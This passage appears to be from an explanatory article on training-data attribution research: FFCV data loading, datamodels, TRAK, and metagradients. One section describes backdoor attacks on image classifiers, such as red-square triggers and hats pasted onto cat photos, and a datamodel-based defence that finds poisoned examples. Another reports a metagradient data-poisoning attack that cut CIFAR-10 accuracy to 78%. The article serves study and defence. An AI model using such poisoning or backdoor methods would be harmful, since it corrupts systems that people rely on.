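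Their own loader, SPDL, also uses threads but needs no special file format. It loaded ImageNet 74% faster than PyTorch's loader, but they did not test it against FFCV. They also ran SPDL on a new version of Python without the global interpreter lock, which raised its peak speed from 2,627 to 3,158 images per second with no changes to its code. As that version spreads, other loaders will be able to use threads more easily, and FFCV will lose part of its advantage.

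FFCV also helps less with many of today's largest models. Leclerc and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are smaller when data loads quickly, as text usually does, or when the model is so large that the GPU is the slowest stage.

### Adoption and current state

MosaicML was an early and prominent user of FFCV. Two of the three ResNet-50 recipes that Leavitt describes use it. The third does not, because FFCV did not work with RandAugment, a method of randomly altering images that MosaicML needed to get above 80% accuracy. The fastxtend project connects FFCV to fastai, a popular library for training neural networks.

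Researchers have continued to use FFCV. *DailyMAE* (2024) presents a training system built on it. With eight GPUs, the system ran 7.2 times as fast as a single GPU that did not have to wait for data, close to the ideal of eight. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026), a study of how to choose training subsets, used FFCV for its ImageNet experiments and took nearly all its settings from FFCV's 16-pass ResNet-18 recipe.

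Development, however, appears to have stopped. Leclerc and colleagues released version 1.0.2 in March 2023, and FFCV's download page lists nothing newer. According to Good First Issue's *libffcv/ffcv* page, updated in December 2025, the code last changed in June 2024 and 120 issues are open, mostly bug reports and requests. FFCV's documentation still specifies Python 3.9 for installation, although Hira and colleagues were already testing with Python 3.13 in early 2025.

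Volunteers have kept FFCV available in Debian, a free operating system. Debian's *News for package ffcv* lists a January 2026 update, but that update uses a copy of the code from May 2024. FFCV therefore remains usable for standard image experiments, though new users may have to solve compatibility problems themselves.

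## Tracing model behaviour to training data: datamodels and TRAK

Fast training made it practical for Madry's group to train the same network many thousands of times on different data. The group used this for data attribution, which means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output, and therefore how that output would change if the network had been trained on other examples.

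Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a boat. Someone could find out which training images that label depended on by removing a few, retraining the classifier and checking whether the label changes. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which can be combined into 2^50,000 different training sets, so researchers need a way to predict the result of retraining without doing it every time.

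### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues built each datamodel as a weighted sum that predicts the output on one input:

predicted output = w₀ + (the sum of wᵢ over every training example i that is present)

Including example i raises the output if its weight wᵢ is positive and lowers it if wᵢ is negative. Each input has its own set of weights. The output is the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so the network is right when the margin is above zero.

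Suppose four training examples have weights 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0, and the constant w₀ is 0.1. If training uses only examples 1 and 3, the predicted margin is 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the network should classify the input correctly. Without example 1, the predicted margin falls to 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the network should get it wrong. Adding example 4 would change neither prediction.

To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues drew many random subsets of the training set, trained a new network on each and recorded its margin on the input. They then chose the weights that minimise

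average of (predicted margin − actual margin)² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Like the penalty in *Smallify*, the second term drives many of the weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that each output depends on relatively few training examples. The same pool of networks can be used for every input because each trained network can classify the whole test set.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Functional Map of the World, whose training set had 21,404 satellite images labelled by land use. For the main results, the team trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and 150,000 on random halves of the satellite images. Including other subset sizes, the team trained about four million networks.

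According to the paper, FFCV allowed each GPU to train more than 5,000 CIFAR-10 networks a day. At that rate, a machine with eight GPUs needs just over a week to train 300,000. Some of this speed came from earlier work on fast training. The team also used FFCV to feed data to the software that fitted the weights.

On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of 100 retrained networks. This figure pools many test images, so part of it comes from some images being easier than others. However, the relationship also held within each of three randomly chosen images that the team plotted separately.

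Removing chosen examples is a harder test, because the weights were fitted to random subsets. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, the team removed the training images with the highest weights and retrained. For about half the test images, removing roughly 200 to 250 training images, at most 0.5% of the total, was enough to make networks misclassify the image on average. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best rival method required removing more than 600. When the team changed labels instead of removing images, 35 wrong labels were enough for half the test images.

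Training images with high weights also tend to look like the test image. The team showed such pairs to annotators, and for about 10% of CIFAR-10's test images, most annotators who reviewed the image picked out a training image from the same scene. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore partly reflect memorisation.

### What a weighted sum can miss

A weighted sum assumes that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. In the case with four examples, removing example 1 always lowers the predicted margin by 0.6. But in real training, removing one of two nearly identical pictures may make little difference, while removing both makes a large one.

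Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that they have very little theoretical justification for using a linear function, but defend it on the grounds that it works. They removed between 10 and 1,280 CIFAR-10 images at a time, chosen in five different ways, and compared the predicted and actual changes in margin. The rank correlation was 0.98, and a similar test on the satellite images gave 0.94. Interactions between examples therefore seem to matter little for removals of this kind. However, the largest removals covered only 2.6% of CIFAR-10, and other subsets could behave differently.

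The size of the random subsets also affects what a datamodel can detect, and no one size is best for every purpose. Half of a large training set will still contain many pictures of planes against blue skies, so no single one seems to matter, even if the group is essential. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, and the fitted datamodel then divides the group's effect among its members. But small subsets also make it harder to identify the few examples on which an unusual picture depends.

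A more flexible function could represent interactions directly. *ModelPred* (2021) describes neural networks that predict a trained model's weights from its training data. This approach needed two new techniques to prevent overfitting, and it measures accuracy by how close the predicted weights are to the real ones, which does not guarantee similar behaviour. A datamodel is more limited, but the weight it assigns to each training example directly gives that example's estimated effect.

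### TRAK

Training hundreds of thousands of networks is practical only when each one is small. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) replaces most of the retraining with a calculation on a few trained networks.

The calculation starts from gradients. For an example z, the gradient lists how much the network's output f would change if each of its weights rose slightly. Park and colleagues used it to approximate the network near its trained weights, θ*, by a linear model:

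f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + gradient(z) · (θ − θ*)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The approximation turns the problem into logistic regression, a simple, well-understood classifier, with gradients as its inputs instead of pixels. Since 1981, statisticians have had a formula for estimating how a logistic regression's output would change if one training example were missing.

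A gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, often many millions, so TRAK next compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a table of random numbers. In most of the experiments, this reduces it to between 4,000 and 20,000 entries. This random projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, which the formula uses. For a network with 300 million weights, the table could take up more than a terabyte, so the software generates the random numbers as needed instead of storing them.

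TRAK then computes a score for each training example i:

score = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(z) and φᵢ are the compressed gradients of the input z and training example i, and Φ is a table of the compressed gradients of all training examples. The score is large when changing the network to fit example i would also raise the output on z. The middle term corrects for gradient directions that many training examples share. The last term uses pᵢ, the probability the network gives to example i's correct label. It shrinks the score of examples the network already classifies confidently, since they have little effect on training.

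Networks trained on the same data can behave differently because training involves chance. TRAK therefore averages over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data. For tasks with many classes, it also sets small scores to zero.

To compare TRAK with other methods, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score. They drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five networks on each half and averaged the five networks' outputs on a given input. To get an attribution method's prediction for each half, they added up its scores for the examples in that half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the networks' actual outputs, averaged over many inputs. A perfect method would score 1, and random guesses would score about 0.

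The table compares TRAK with datamodels and influence functions. Influence functions are an older method that uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight. QNLI is a language task in which a model called BERT judges whether a passage answers a question. The times are for a single A100 GPU.

| Task | Method | Networks trained | Hours | Score |
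|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels | 5,000 | 42 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence functions | 1 | 333 | 0.04 |
| QNLI | TRAK | 10 | 11 | 0.42 |
| QNLI | Datamodels | 20,000 | 2,933 | 0.34 |
| QNLI | Influence functions | 1 | 300 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 49 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet | Datamodels | 30,000 | 8,750 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | Influence functions | 20 | Over 1,600 | 0.04 |

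TRAK did better than both in a small fraction of the computing time, though datamodels can be more accurate than TRAK when they use more networks than in the table. The times for influence functions are less certain because the team extrapolated them from measurements on 50 to 100 inputs.

None of the scores is high, and on ImageNet, TRAK's ranking of the retrained networks correlates only weakly with the true ranking. TRAK is still good enough for some purposes. When the team looked for training images whose removal would flip a CIFAR-10 prediction, TRAK with 100 networks did about as well as datamodels with 50,000.

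The objection about interactions applies to TRAK too, since the test adds up separate scores for each example. TRAK introduces a second approximation by treating the network itself as linear, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as this approximation does.

### Detecting backdoor attacks

Attribution can also help find training examples that someone has tampered with. In a backdoor attack, an attacker might add a small red square to 1% of the training images and label them all "dog". The trained model behaves normally on ordinary pictures, but labels any picture containing the square "dog".

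Many backdoor defences look for training examples that stand out from the rest. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this cannot work in general, because a trigger may be no different from an ordinary feature of the data. Leclerc was one of the paper's four equal first authors. The team used 3DB to generate images of hats and pasted them onto ImageNet's cat pictures. The resulting pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, but a model trained on them was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

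Some triggers work without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". In both cases, the model has learned to associate a visible pattern with a label, and the data doesn't show whether someone planted the pattern. A defender must therefore assume something about the clean data or the attack. The examples are convincing, but they don't formally prove the argument. They also show how such assumptions can fail, since a defence designed for small triggers could miss the hats.

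Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as the improvement in the model's output on examples with that feature when the training set gains one more of them:

strength at k = (average output with k + 1 such examples) − (average output with k)

The comparison covers only features that occur in the same number of examples as the trigger. An effective attack must have a large effect with few examples, so the trigger's strength must be high at some value of k. If an equally common natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the trigger first.

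To find the strongest feature, the team fitted a datamodel for every training image, using only networks trained without that image. Images with the same trigger should have high weights in one another's datamodels, because training on one helps the network recognise the trigger in the others. The software searches for a group of images whose weights for one another are unusually high compared with those of images outside the group. There are too many possible groups to check them all, so it starts with a random one and swaps images in and out for as long as this improves the result. It repeats the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. The team then removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in the groups it found, and retrained.

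They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each. In one attack, which altered 1.5% of the training images, the model correctly classified 19.9% of images with the trigger before the defence and 85.1% after it. Across all eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 83% and 85% after the defence, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

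An existing defence by Jin and colleagues did slightly better than the datamodel method on six of the eight attacks. The datamodel method's main advantage was consistency. On one of the other two attacks, it reached 85%, while the existing defence reached only 71%.

The assumption failed at first for an attack that altered 5% of the images. Even a random half of the data contained so many altered images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. This is the same problem as with the planes against blue skies, and smaller subsets solved it here too. The trigger was again easy to detect when each subset held 30% of the data. But the team diagnosed the problem because they knew which images were altered, and a real defender would not. The method also needs 100,000 networks, which is another obstacle to using it on larger models.

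### Language models and metagradients

Park and colleagues also tested TRAK on mT5-small, a language model with about 300 million weights. They trained it further on short texts containing facts, then tried to identify which texts it had learned each fact from. A standard benchmark counts a text as correct if it states the fact. On this benchmark, TRAK scored 0.42 out of 1, while BM25, an ordinary text-search method that does not use the model, scored 0.77.

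The ranking reversed when they removed the selected texts and retrained. Removing the texts TRAK selected lowered the model's accuracy on the facts by 34%, compared with 10% for those the search engine retrieved and 12% for those labelled correct in the benchmark. A model can apparently learn a fact from texts that never state it. For example, a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian might help it infer that a person from Korea is Korean. Attribution is therefore better than text search for finding what caused the model to give an answer, though text search is better for finding evidence that supports the answer.

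The computation TRAK requires remains a problem for larger language models. It needs several trained networks and a gradient for every training example in each, and both take more computation as models grow. Snapshots saved during a single training run can replace some of the separate networks. On CIFAR-10, 100 snapshots from five runs scored 0.329, not far below the 0.355 from 100 separate runs. Using snapshots saves training time, but TRAK must still compute all the gradients.

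*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), whose authors include Engstrom, Ilyas and Madry but not Leclerc, describes a different method. It gives each training example an adjustable importance and calculates exactly how a slight change in that importance would affect the final model's output. The result is a metagradient, a gradient taken through the whole training process. Calculating it requires neither a pool of retrained networks nor TRAK's linear approximation.

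The calculation works backwards from the end of training and needs the model's state at every step. Saving every state would take far too much storage, so the team's algorithm, REPLAY, saves only some and reruns short stretches of training to recover the rest. If training takes T steps and the user divides each stretch into k parts, REPLAY runs training 1 + logₖ(T) times in total. For 1,000 steps and k = 10, that means four runs and a few dozen saved states instead of 1,000. Engstrom and colleagues report that REPLAY can handle models with billions of weights and thousands of training steps.

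They used metagradients to improve the training set a little at a time. In a competition to choose training data for CLIP, their gain was twice that of the previous leader. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, training on the examples they selected worked better than training on the full set. They also used the technique to alter training data so that a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%.

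With standard training methods, metagradients are often infinite or useless, so the team redesigned training to make its results change more smoothly. The method also has to repeat training exactly, with the same data order and random choices, which may be impossible for a model that someone else has already trained. An exact metagradient measures the effect of slightly changing an example's importance, but removing the example is a much larger change, and its effect may differ.

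Tracing a single answer is also a different task from choosing a good training set. One metagradient calculation covers every training example but only one output, so explaining many answers would require many calculations. A pool of networks trained for datamodels can be reused for any number of inputs, but training one requires far too much computation for a large language model. The gains with Gemma-2B show that metagradients can guide the choice of data at that scale, but not that they can reliably explain individual answers.
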